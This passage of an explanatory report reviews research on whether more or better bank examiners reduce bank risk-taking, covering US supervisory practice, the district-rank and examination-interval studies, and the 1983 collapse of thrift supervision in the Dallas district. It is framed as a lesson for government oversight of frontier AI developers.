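# Does better-staffed supervision change what firms do? Evidence from banks and what it implies for overseeing AI developers

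## What supervisors do and why their effect is hard to measure

Bank supervisors are government agencies that continually monitor individual banks, judge the risks each one runs and make it correct the dangerous ones. In the United States, the states share this work with three federal agencies: the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Their inspectors, called examiners, take years to train. Do banks behave differently when a government hires more examiners, or better ones?

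In the studies reviewed in *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), more intensive supervision generally goes with less risk-taking and does little harm to profits, though they disagree about whether banks also lend less. Hirtle and Kovner both worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor, and some of the best data in the field are confidential records that only insiders can use. Even insiders have found the effect of supervision hard to measure, because examiners focus on banks that have problems.

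Governments that want to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same question. Some have set up AI institutes, whose technical staff test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes are only a few years old, while banks have had examiners for generations, so the measurements of supervision's effect come from banks.

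### Regulation and supervision

Regulation is the written rules a firm must follow. Supervision is what happens when somebody goes and looks.

A hypothetical bank lends to office developers. A rule requires its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, to stay above a fixed share of its assets. The bank reports its ratio and passes. An examiner then reads a few dozen loan files and finds property valuations made before the local office market fell. Staff mention that the lending team approved the largest loans at a meeting without the chief risk officer. The bank is still above the minimum, but the examiner now has good reason to press it to revalue the properties and include the risk officer in meetings about large loans.

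A model by economists at the New York Fed and MIT, described in Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), distinguishes regulators from supervisors by the information they can use. Regulators can use only "hard" information, such as a capital ratio. Supervisors can also use "soft" information, such as whether a bank's risk managers have any say in important decisions. Soft information takes judgement to interpret, so an examiner may raise the alarm about a healthy bank or miss problems at a troubled one. More monitoring makes the examiner's assessment more reliable. It also discourages the bank from taking excessive risk, so supervision can work even where examiners find nothing to correct.

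Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, notes that active oversight of this kind is rare elsewhere in administrative law. Most agencies write rules and punish violations, but bank examiners can also object to how a bank runs its business.

### A bank examination from start to finish

The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), part of its examiners' manual, describes how the agency examines the banks it supervises. Each bank gets a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months. The interval can be 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets, plenty of capital, good ratings, no formal order against it and no recent change of owner. An examiner-in-charge leads the team. At larger, more complex or riskier banks, the examination runs all year. Examiners carry out a series of targeted reviews, talk to management often,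 and combine the findings in one report at the end of the cycle.

The team has access to all the bank's records and employees. Examiners read internal reports, question auditors, risk managers and directors, and test a sample of transactions. If the bank's own controls hold up under testing, examiners can often rely on its internal reports for what they don't test. They therefore use judgement in deciding how much to check themselves.

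Supervisors then give the bank a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. They score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 to 5.

| Overall rating | Condition of the bank | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
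| 1 | Sound in every respect, with minor weaknesses at most | None beyond routine |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that management can correct | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; failure unlikely | More supervision than normal, sometimes an enforcement action |
| 4 | Serious deficiencies that management is not resolving; failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement action in most cases |
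| 5 | Critically deficient; failure highly probable | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help to survive |

Examiners set the overall rating by weighing the six components rather than averaging them, and the manual directs them to give management special consideration. Supervisors analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 for a proposal published in May by the agencies' joint council on examination standards (FFIEC, 2026). They found that the management score had influenced the overall rating most. The bank's directors and senior managers learn the rating, but with narrow exceptions they may not disclose it.

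On 4 December, FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision of the rating scale that keeps its basic structure but ties ratings more closely to material financial risk. Each agency still has to adopt the revision, and OCC examiners will use the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a private demand called a "matter requiring attention". The bank draws up a plan, and supervisors approve it and check progress against a timetable. A recent joint rule from the OCC and FDIC, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), narrowed the grounds for such demands. Examiners at the two agencies now need an actual violation of banking law, or an imprudent practice that has caused material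 financial harm or could reasonably be expected to cause it. They can raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The main studies of bank examiners predate it, so the examiners they covered had more room to object to a bank's procedures before any loss was expected.

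A bank that is slow to do what supervisors ask may face a public enforcement order. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) lists the possible consequences: limits on growth, dividends, share buybacks and mergers, as well as fines.

The last step is to close the bank. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) shows that US banks typically fail because supervisors decide to close them, and that they base that decision on book equity, the value of the owners' stake as recorded in the bank's accounts. Examiners help to produce this seemingly objective number, because they make troubled banks recognise losses that the banks would rather postpone.

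### The parts of supervisory capacity

"Better-staffed" can mean several things. Supervisory capacity, as the term is used here, has four parts:

- **Headcount.** Hirtle and Kovner cite about 3,700 professional supervisory staff at the Federal Reserve, and about 3,500 and 5,800 employees in all at the OCC and FDIC. The figures compare badly, since the FDIC's includes people who manage the insurance fund and wind up failed banks.
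- **Skill.** Examiners come from risk management, accounting, financial analysis and public policy, and some have worked in lending or trading. The Federal Reserve puts its own through training programmes that last several years.
- **Access.** This means what examiners get to see in practice, and how soon. An examiner who works an hour from a bank will probably pick up more than one who flies in.
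- **Tools.** Stress-test models, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, are one example. Data systems and computing power are others.

Legal authority, meaning the power to demand records, issue orders, impose fines and close a firm, is separate from capacity. The two overlap a little, since an examiner's access rests on a statute. But two agencies with identical powers can differ enormously in what they find, and a legislature can grant a power that nobody on the staff knows how to use. The bank cases are useful because one part of capacity tends to vary while the law stays roughly constant. Some banks got more examiner hours than similar banks elsewhere, one district lost nearly all its supervisors, and some banks were assigned a stricter examiner than others.

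Capacity is a property of the agency, while supervisory intensity is the amount of supervision that one firm receives. Researchers usually measure intensity in examiner hours or number of examinations. Hours are a crude measure because a trainee's hour counts the same as a veteran's. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the quality of supervision.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

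Supervisors deliberately send more examiners to large and troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get many examiner hours with banks that get few is a poor way to measure the effect of supervision.

Hirtle and colleagues used Federal Reserve time records from 2006 to 2014 and found that banking companies with poor ratings (3 to 5) received two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones. Liberty Street Economics reported a smaller gap, with a 3-rated bank receiving 66 percent more hours than a 1-rated one. It also reported that a bank twice the size of another receives 62 percent more hours. If that ratio holds at all sizes, a bank ten times as large receives about five times the hours.

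Correia and colleagues found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. This makes the effect of supervision harder to measure, because examiners will tend to be concentrated at banks that are about to get worse.

A hypothetical example with four banks of equal size shows why the effect of supervision is hard to measure. Suppose that every 1,000 examiner hours actually lower a bank's share of bad loans by half a percentage point.

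| Bank | Bad loans if no examiner came | Examiner hours | Bad loans in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cautious) | 3% | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| B (cautious) | 3% | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| C (reckless) | 10% | 4,000 | 8.0% |
| D (reckless) | 10% | 6,000 | 7.0% |

A researcher sees only the last two columns. Banks C and D average 5,000 hours of supervision and 7.5 percent bad loans, while A and B average 1,500 hours and 2.25 percent. On those averages, each extra 1,000 hours seems to add 1.5 percentage points of bad loans, so supervision looks harmful even though it helped at all four banks.

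Comparing A with B, or C with D, recovers the true half-point effect. But the researcher has to know which banks are alike, and that information is in the column nobody can see. If B got twice the hours of A because an examiner had heard something worrying about B, the two banks were never alike, and the comparison misleads again.

Researchers have three main ways around this, and they often combine them.

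**Matching** pairs each heavily supervised bank with a lightly supervised one of similar size, business and market position. It accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Researchers also should not match banks on outcomes that supervision can affect, such as bad loans, because doing so removes the effect they are trying to measure.

**Difference-in-differences** compares how much two groups change over time, not their levels. If bad loans rise from 2 to 5 percent at banks that lost their examiners and from 3 to 4 percent at banks that kept them, the estimated effect is 3 minus 1, or 2 percentage points. The method assumes that bad loans would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no bank had lost its examiners.

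**A natural experiment** is a circumstance that gives some banks more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition. The Federal Reserve's district boundaries date from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, and a mid-sized bank may be among the largest in one district, where it would get more attention from supervisors, but not in another. Researchers have also used office closures and size cut-offs for annual examinations.

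A natural experiment gives the most convincing reason why one bank got more supervisory hours than another, but it can still mislead. Supervisors have limited staff, and Liberty Street Economics found that when banks in a Federal Reserve district are in distress, supervisors take hours away from small banks but not from large ones. If the "unaffected" group loses examiners too, the comparison no longer measures the effect it was meant to measure.

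### What researchers can measure

Bad loans are the most common measure. A loan usually counts as bad, or nonperforming, once the borrower is 90 days late or the bank has stopped booking interest on it. Researchers also look at how much a bank's earnings swing over time. They use those swings to calculate a distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations earnings would have to fall to wipe out the owners' equity. Bank failures and their cost to the insurance fund come closest to measuring what the public cares about. Lending and profits also matter, because supervision that made banks safe by stopping them from lending would not be worthwhile.

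Examiners directly influence several of these numbers. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision during the 2008 financial crisis led to more recognised losses and more closures, but lowered the insurance fund's cost when a bank failed. Someone who looked only at losses and closures would conclude that the strict supervisors had done worse.

CAMELS and other supervisory ratings are even weaker measures of success, since supervisors award them and can change the scale. About 80 percent of US banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in mid-2026, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Federal Reserve revised its rating system for large banks between those dates, so the rise alone doesn't show that the banks improved.

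Failures pose a different problem because there are too few of them, especially among the large banks that get the most attention. Suppose a bank has a 1-in-200 chance of failing in any year, and better supervision halves it. If a researcher followed 100 banks with ordinary supervision and 100 with better supervision for five years, on average 2.5 banks would fail in the first group and 1.25 in the second. About one time in three, the better-supervised group would have at least as many failures as the other by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researcher would need roughly 9,400 bank-years in each group. That estimate assumes failures occur independently, but in reality they cluster in crises.

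A single bank failure is even weaker evidence about supervision. Liberty Street Economics argues that it is nearly impossible to infer from one failure whether the bank was reckless, the supervisor was inattentive or both were unlucky, since a prudent bank with a competent supervisor can still fail in an extreme year. Most studies therefore use bad loans and earnings volatility, which can be measured from banks' quarterly reports, and assume that a bank with few bad loans and steady earnings is less likely to fail.

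## Banks that received more examiner hours because of their location

Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts has its own Reserve Bank, which hires its own examiners and decides how they spend their time. Its managers are likely to worry most about the biggest banks in their own district. The district borders still reflect where the banking centres were in 1913, so banks of the same size can rank very differently depending on where they are. In December 2014, a bank with $20 billion in assets would have been the third largest in the St. Louis district but well outside the top five in the San Francisco district, where the fifth largest had $39 billion. The St. Louis bank should therefore get more attention than an identical bank in San Francisco.

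Hirtle and colleagues based their study on this accident of geography. They revised it in 2019 and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020. They studied bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, but they call them banks.

### Measuring the extra hours

The time records for 2006 to 2014 come from examiners at the Reserve Banks, who report how many hours they spend on each institution. Hirtle and colleagues added up the hours for each bank in each quarter. The records leave out hours worked by Federal Reserve staff in Washington and any work that examiners did not assign to a particular bank.

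The researchers predicted each bank's hours from its size, number of legal entities, type of charter, mix of business, recent performance and confidential rating. Those characteristics explain slightly more than half of the variation in hours. They then tested whether banks that ranked high in their district received more hours than these characteristics predicted. A bank counted as "top" if it was among the five largest in its district, or if its assets were within 25 percent of the fifth-largest bank's. The 25 percent margin keeps trivial differences in size from deciding which banks count as top. Depending on the controls, top banks received between 2.2 and 3.2 times as many hours as comparable banks.

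To see whether the extra hours made a difference, Hirtle and colleagues looked at bank results from 1991 to 2014. They could work out a bank's rank for the whole period but had to assume that top banks also got extra attention before 2006. For each quarter, they estimated how likely a bank was to be top in its district, given its size, complexity, charters, loans, deposits, share of the local deposit market and whether its shares traded publicly. They left bad loans and profits out of this estimate because those were the outcomes they wanted to compare. They then matched each top bank with the two banks in other districts that were not top but had the closest estimated likelihood.

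This produced 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks and twice as many observations of their matches. The median top bank had about $10 billion in assets, and the matches were almost the same size. But the average top bank ranked fourth by size in its district, while the average match ranked eleventh. In the years with time records, the top banks got about twice as many examiner hours as their matches.

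### What happened at the banks with more hours

| | Top banks | Matched banks | Gap after controlling for district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, share of all loans | 1.43% | 1.90% | −0.22 points (not significant) |
| Quarters with an extreme bad-loan ratio | 3% | 8% | −3.4 points |
| Volatility of return on assets (standard deviation, in points) | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| Return on assets | 1.02% | 0.97% | −0.02 points (not significant) |
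| Yearly asset growth | 11.0% | 10.7% | −0.6 points (not significant) |

Hirtle and colleagues summarise the first row as showing that the bad-loan ratio is 15 to 25 percent lower at top banks. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for steadier earnings. The gap in average bad loans is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simple comparison, and it is not significant after they control for district.

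The benefit came mostly in bad times. When the banking industry was doing well, top banks had a bad-loan ratio about 0.1 percentage points below their matches. In downturns the gap was about 0.8 points. For commercial property loans, the gap grew from almost nothing to about 1.5 points, when 4.4 percent of those loans were bad at the average bank in the sample. With district controls, the increase in the gap during downturns is statistically significant only for residential and commercial property loans. Still, someone who judged these examiners after a few good years would probably have concluded that the extra hours were wasted.

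Top banks were about as profitable as their matches and did not grow significantly more slowly, but the growth estimate is imprecise. With district controls, the data are compatible with top banks growing as much as two percentage points a year more slowly, enough to hurt borrowers.

It is unclear what the examiners did with the extra time. Top banks did not receive significantly more enforcement actions or private demands to fix problems, and they were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a risk committee. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that examiners give a bank's own risk managers more influence and pass on good practices from other banks, but they could not test this. Consumer loans were the only category in which top banks did no better. Lenders approve those loans largely by credit score, so an examiner's judgement may add less.

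In the same data, simply comparing banks that received more and fewer examiner hours gives a misleading result. Across all the banks with time records, a bank with twice the hours of a similar bank had about 0.2 percentage points more bad loans. When the researchers used only the variation in hours that came from a bank's rank in its district, doubling the hours was associated with about 0.5 percentage points fewer bad loans.

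### What 20 percent more hours would do

The study's best-known result is that 20 percent more supervisory hours are associated with earnings that are 9 to 10 percent less volatile. Hirtle and colleagues scaled this figure down from the result for banks that received about twice as many hours.

The calculation measures hours in logarithms, so equal percentage changes are equal steps. The gap in hours between top banks and their matches was 0.67 in logarithms. A 20 percent increase is 0.18, or 27 percent of that gap. Top banks' earnings were about 35 percent less volatile, averaging the comparisons with and without district controls. Taking 27 percent of that difference, a 20 percent increase in hours corresponds to about 9.5 percent less volatility. A separate estimate, using only the 2006 to 2014 data, gives 9 percent.

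Hirtle and colleagues converted this effect into capital using the distance to default, which is measured in standard deviations of earnings. In the 2006 to 2014 data, 20 percent more examiner hours add about 2.3 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 0.76 percent of assets, so a bank without the extra hours would need additional equity of roughly 1.7 percent of assets to be equally safe. A small adjustment for earnings lowers the estimate to 1.6 percent, and their full range is about 1.5 to 2 percent. They warn that these estimates do not mean a regulator could raise hours by 20 percent and let banks hold less capital.

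In the study, something close to a doubling of examiner hours cut volatility by about 35 percent, less than the almost half you would get by multiplying the 9 or 10 percent by five. The comparison doesn't cover an increase from double to quadruple the hours. The estimate also describes a lasting difference in attention, because 96 percent of top banks in any given quarter were still top in the next. It therefore doesn't show what a one-year surge in hours would achieve. The study also doesn't cover the near-disappearance of examiners from a district, which *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines separately.

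### Why the estimate of extra hours changed

Hirtle and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the five largest banks in a district got 15 to 50 percent more examiner hours than banks of similar size elsewhere (*How Does Supervision Affect Banks?*, Liberty Street Economics). By 2019 their estimate was more than 100 percent, and they do not explain the change.

Neither the definition of "top" banks nor the added controls explain the difference between the 2016 and 2019 figures. The 2016 figure covers only the five largest banks, while the 2019 definition adds banks of nearly the same size. But when the 2019 version tests only the top five, they still get at least twice the hours. The 2019 version also controls for more characteristics, but top banks already had almost three times the hours when the only controls were size, complexity and type of charter. Adding controls for district lowers this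 to a little over twice the hours. The remaining explanations are the choice of banks and the handling of the time records. The 2019 version excludes the smaller half of banks and unusual firms such as credit card lenders. It also counts a quarter without records as zero hours if examiners had reported time at that bank before. Measuring how much either choice matters would require the older data.

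Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used Federal Reserve time records going back to 1998 and found that top banks received 86 percent more examiner hours, close to the gap in the matched sample.

The disagreement matters because a smaller gap in hours implies a larger effect per hour. If top banks got 86 percent more hours, the 35 percent gap in volatility implies that 20 percent more hours reduce volatility by about 10 percent. If they got only 50 percent more, the reduction is about 16 percent. The evidence that top banks were less volatile is therefore stronger than any estimate of the effect per hour.

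### Other explanations for the difference

Perhaps top banks would have been safer anyway. Hirtle and colleagues considered several reasons why.

A district whose largest banks are modest in size might also have a calmer economy, which would make those banks look safer regardless of supervision. To account for this, the researchers also matched the banks ranked sixth to fifteenth in each district with similar banks elsewhere. If a whole district is calm, those banks should look safer than their matches too, and the method subtracts that advantage from the top banks' advantage. The top banks' earnings are still steadier after this adjustment. The evidence that they have fewer bad loans on average is weaker. When the researchers also leave out the New York district, the gap shrinks to 0.1 percentage points and could easily be chance, though bad loans at top banks remain less volatile.

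Examiners also differ in skill, which hours don't measure. If a Reserve Bank sends its best examiners to its largest banks, part of the apparent effect of more hours comes from having better examiners. But if the best examiners work in the big banking centres, where many of the matched banks are, the study understates the benefit of extra hours. Hirtle and colleagues think it unlikely that examiners are simply more productive in districts with smaller banks, but they cannot rule it out.

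The most troublesome alternative explanation is franchise value, the worth of the profits a bank can expect from its established position. A bank with a strong position in its home region has more to lose from taking risks, so it may be careful even without examiners. The original matching included each bank's share of local deposits, which should capture some of this. In a further test, the researchers also matched on recent profits, growth and the ratio of a bank's stock market value to the accounting value of its equity. Top banks still had fewer bad loans and steadier share prices, but the gap in earnings volatility fell from 0.15 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Hirtle and colleagues regard their conclusions as robust, which is fair for bad loans and share prices but less convincing for earnings volatility, the measure behind the 20 percent calculation.

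One complication is that supervision may itself raise a bank's market value. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti 2019) studies the Federal Reserve's decision in March 2006 to stop requiring detailed quarterly reports from most bank holding companies with $150 million to $500 million in assets. Fed staff had used those reports to compare banks with their peers and flag signs of distress without visiting them. The number of companies in the two affected peer groups fell from 1,425 to 172.

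Bisetti compared 108 listed companies below the new $500 million threshold with 100 somewhat larger ones that still had to report. The ratio of market value to accounting value fell by 7 percent at the companies that lost the monitoring, relative to the larger ones. Their spending on outside professionals rose by 25 percent, mostly for advice on internal controls. Bisetti interprets this to mean that the Federal Reserve had been monitoring managers for free, and shareholders now had to pay for monitoring themselves or accept managers who served their own interests. Some companies kept filing the detailed reports voluntarily and lost about as much value as the rest, which suggests that investors were not reacting only to having less information.

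If this is right, matching banks on market value removes some of the effect that Hirtle and colleagues wanted to measure, and the weaker result for earnings volatility is less damaging than it looks. But Bisetti's evidence comes from desk-based monitoring of small banks, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of a $10 billion bank with examiners on site.

The study can't match the very largest banks, because no bank of similar size ranks below the top group in another district. As a result, nearly two in five observations of top banks drop out of the matched sample. The largest bank left in the top group had just under $100 billion in assets, while the largest in the country had $2.6 trillion. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

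### More frequent examinations at small banks

Small, healthy banks can go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. In 2006, the size limit for this longer interval rose from $250 million in assets to $500 million. In *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Rezende and Wu (2013) used data from 1994 to 2012 to compare healthy banks on either side of the limit. Because the limit moved, they could separate the effect of examinations from the effects of anything else that changes at $250 million or $500 million.

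Banks just above the limit had about 98 fewer days between examinations. Shortening that gap by 100 days lowered the share of bad loans by 0.64 percentage points and raised the return on equity by 1.68 points. At the average bank, about 1 percent of loans were bad and the return on equity was 12 percent. Two years later, 0.43 points of the improvement in bad loans remained.

This effect on bad loans is so large that it is hard to take at face value. Examinations became roughly a quarter more frequent, and bad loans fell by more than half their average level. In the study by Hirtle and colleagues, twice the hours was associated with a reduction of at most a quarter. Each examination may matter more at a small bank that is rarely examined, but the estimate also varies with how Rezende and Wu analyse the data. The reduction is 0.42 points for national banks alone and more than 0.64 points when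 they include only banks close to the limit, though bad loans fall in each analysis.

In *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, Emmons (2012) objected that an early draft of Rezende and Wu's paper was a study of community banks and provided no evidence about large US banks. In the later version, Rezende and Wu accept that their results may apply less well to banks far from the limits.

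### Where an extra hour is worth most

Eisenbach and colleagues model each Reserve Bank as dividing a fixed number of examiner hours among its banks to minimize the risk of distress, giving some banks more weight than others. They fitted the model to data from 1998 to 2014 on about 770 banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The average bank got about 1,500 hours a year, somewhat less than one full-time examiner works.

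A bank twice as large gets nearly twice the examiner hours. A 3-rated bank gets about 3.7 times as many as a 1-rated bank of the same size. Both effects are stronger than in the 2016 summary of the same project.

The hours a bank gets are not the same as the hours it needs. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the hours required to hold the risk of distress at a given level grow with a bank's assets raised to the power of about 0.6:

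hours needed ∝ assets^0.6

Supervision has economies of scale. Doubling a bank's size multiplies the hours needed by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so splitting one bank into two equal halves would raise the total hours needed by about a third. Large banks still get hours almost in proportion to their size because, in the model, supervisors care much more about trouble at a large bank.

The exponent ranges from 0.52 to 0.76 depending on the definition of distress, and the highest estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 1, a value that would mean no economies of scale. Larger banks may also be safer, perhaps because their loans are more diverse, which would look the same in the data as being easier to supervise.

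Eisenbach and colleagues used a bank's rank in its district, the examination schedule of small banks, and the workload from other banks in the district to estimate the effect of examiner hours. A bank loses examiner time when its neighbours get into trouble, for reasons unrelated to its own condition. All three sources suggest that more hours reduce severe stress, defined as failure or a rating of 4 or 5. Together they imply that doubling the hours lowers the chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. The reduction is about 8 points at banks already in some difficulty, with a rating of 3 or worse, and close to zero at banks rated 1.

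Supervisors award those ratings themselves, so severe stress is not an independent measure. But Eisenbach and colleagues also find that doubling the hours lowers the chance of very poor earnings from about 10 percent to about 8 percent. Extrapolating such estimates is risky. Their failure estimate implies that doubling the hours cuts the yearly chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, but only 0.5 percent of banks failed in an average year, so the estimate can describe only small changes in hours.

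After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half, but the need for supervision grew faster because the Fed had also taken on new firms such as Goldman Sachs and many of its existing banks were in worse shape. By 2009, the model's estimate of the value of an additional supervisory hour was more than 50 percent higher than in 2006, and it did not return to roughly the 2006 level until 2014. In the meantime, banks with less than $10 billion in assets lost over 20 percent of their hours, while hours at larger banks rose by about 90 percent. The model implies that this shift increased risk at small banks by more than it reduced risk at large ones.

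Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower through 2013 if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with its 2014 staffing. The estimate assumes that the additional examiners would have been as useful as the existing ones from the start. Examiners take years to train, so the Federal Reserve would have had to hire them well before anyone knew a crisis was coming.

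They also compare costs and benefits. The Federal Reserve spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation in 2017, so a 1 percent increase would cost $16 million. By their estimate, 1 percent more examiner hours would lower the average bank's yearly chance of failure by 0.012 percentage points. The banks the Federal Reserve supervised held $19 trillion in assets, and a failure destroys about 12 percent of a bank's assets, so the expected saving is about $270 million a year. Federal Reserve examiners also rely on the work of the FDIC and the OCC, and raising those agencies' budgets by 1 percent as well would bring the cost to $47 million.

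This calculation is weakest in applying one average effect to every bank. A few very large banks hold much of the $19 trillion, and the failure estimate is weak evidence about them because only one top-ranked bank in the sample failed. But the calculation would have to overstate the saving almost sixfold before the additional staff cost more than they saved.

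## A district that lost almost all its supervisors in 1983

The studies of examiner hours compare banks that got a lot of supervision with banks that got somewhat less. In September 1983, supervision nearly stopped for almost 500 savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and traditionally used them to make home mortgages. In 1980, thrifts nationwide held about a quarter of the assets of all US deposit-taking institutions and roughly half of the country's mortgages.

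Kandrac and Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, realised that this was a natural experiment. They describe it in detail in an earlier version of their study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018).

### Who supervised the thrifts

Thrifts had separate supervisors from commercial banks. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington wrote the federal rules and ran the fund that insured deposits. The Board oversaw twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned and borrowed from.

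Examiners worked for the Board in Washington and checked whether a thrift's books complied with the rules, but they had no authority to judge what its loans were worth or to make it set money aside for losses. Supervisors worked for the regional Home Loan Banks. They acted on the examiners' reports, visited thrifts, judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix problems. Only the Board could issue a formal order, but it preferred to let the regional Banks settle matters by agreement. The regional supervisors therefore exercised most of the judgement in the system.

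Supervision was weak even before 1983. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, examiners and supervisors distrusted each other, and supervisors sometimes waited months for an examination report. The Board generally had just five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it pursued only its strongest cases.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The Home Loan Bank for the five states had been in Little Rock, Arkansas, since 1932. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to bring it to Dallas, but Arkansas's members of Congress resisted. The most powerful of them, Senator John McClellan, died in 1977, and in 1983 the Board approved the move. Its stated reason was Dallas's better transport links, including a major airport. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, surveyed the district's thrifts and found that they neither clearly favoured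 nor opposed the move.

The district lost its supervisors for reasons unrelated to how risky its thrifts were, which makes the case useful. California's thrift supervisor also lost most of its staff, going from 178 people in 1978 to 44 in 1983. But many of the state's largest thrifts were switching to federal charters in those years, and California loosened its own rules, so it is hard to say how much of the later trouble there came from the loss of staff.

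The Little Rock office moved within a few months of the decision and offered its employees little help relocating. Joseph Settle, its president, had warned the Board's chairman that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Almost all of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, and only two, William Churchill and Charles Brooks, were field agents. They split the district's 550,000 square miles between them along the Red River.

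Each agent now had almost 250 thrifts to watch. About 85 of those had federal charters, according to the first draft of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017). Later in the savings and loan crisis, each supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts. At that ratio, the district would have needed about 165 supervisors.

The Board's examiners did not leave in such numbers, but the move disrupted their work too. In the following year, examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent in the district and held steady nationwide. That figure understates the decline, because most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, when several days had been normal.

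### Comparing thrifts under the same rules

Kandrac and Schlusche used difference-in-differences to compare the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere, from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. They left out state-chartered thrifts because state laws differed. Federally chartered thrifts all faced the same capital requirements and limits on what they could invest in, so a rule change could not explain why one district's thrifts began to behave differently.

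Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just given thrifts more freedom to make risky property investments, and few thrift managers understood them. Kandrac and Schlusche added up three kinds of these investments: loans on commercial property, loans to developers for buying and building on land, and stakes in subsidiaries that could do things the thrift itself could not, such as develop housing. The Board had long considered such lending risky. Until 1980, its capital formula required thrifts to hold capital equal to 3 percent of a single-family mortgage, 7 percent of a commercial property loan and 8 percent of a development loan.

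At the end of 1982, these investments made up 9.8 percent of assets at the district's thrifts and 7.3 percent elsewhere. The two shares changed in parallel in the year before the move. Afterwards, the share rose sharply in the district and stayed nearly flat elsewhere.

The average effect was 5.0 percentage points of assets in the simplest comparison, and 3.3 to 3.6 points after controlling for the local economy and each thrift's earlier condition. Commercial property loans and development loans contributed about equally, and thrifts held fewer home mortgages in their place. These averages run only to the middle of 1985, and the gap grew to more than 7 points by the end of that year.

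This was a dangerous amount of extra risk for an industry whose capital averaged about 3.5 percent of assets. By the end of 1985, a hypothetical thrift with $100 million in assets and $3.5 million in capital would have had $7 million more in risky property investments than it would have had with ordinary supervision.

| Loss on the extra $7 million | Amount lost | Capital left |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.5 million | $3.0 million, about the legal minimum |
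| 20% | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 50% | $3.5 million | None |

Much of the industry's capital existed only on paper. Excluding items such as goodwill (the amount a thrift paid for another company above the value of that company's assets), the average thrift's capital was less than 1 percent of its assets. If the hypothetical thrift had $1 million of capital excluding those items, a 15 percent loss on the extra investments would wipe it out.

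The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points because they made more use of accounting items that the Board let them count as capital. One of these was the loss on assets they had already sold, which they could spread over ten years. Without such items, their capital ratio fell by about one point relative to other thrifts. Anyone who monitored only the reported ratios would have thought these thrifts were getting slightly safer.

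### Oil, Texas and thrifts with nothing to lose

The obvious alternative explanation is an energy boom, which could have encouraged property lending whatever the supervisors did. Mining, which here mostly means oil and gas, made up about 19 percent of the economy in the district's states and 3 percent elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore repeated the comparison with several other groups.

| Comparison | Extra risky investments, no controls (points of assets) | With controls |
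|---|---|---|
| District and all other districts | 5.0 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| District and the neighbouring Atlanta district | 4.7 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| District and 167 similar thrifts elsewhere | 5.1 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| District and five other oil states | 3.0 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 9.1 | 4.7 to 5.0 |
| Texas and the rest of the district | 1.1 (not significant) | −1.8 to −0.5 (not significant) |

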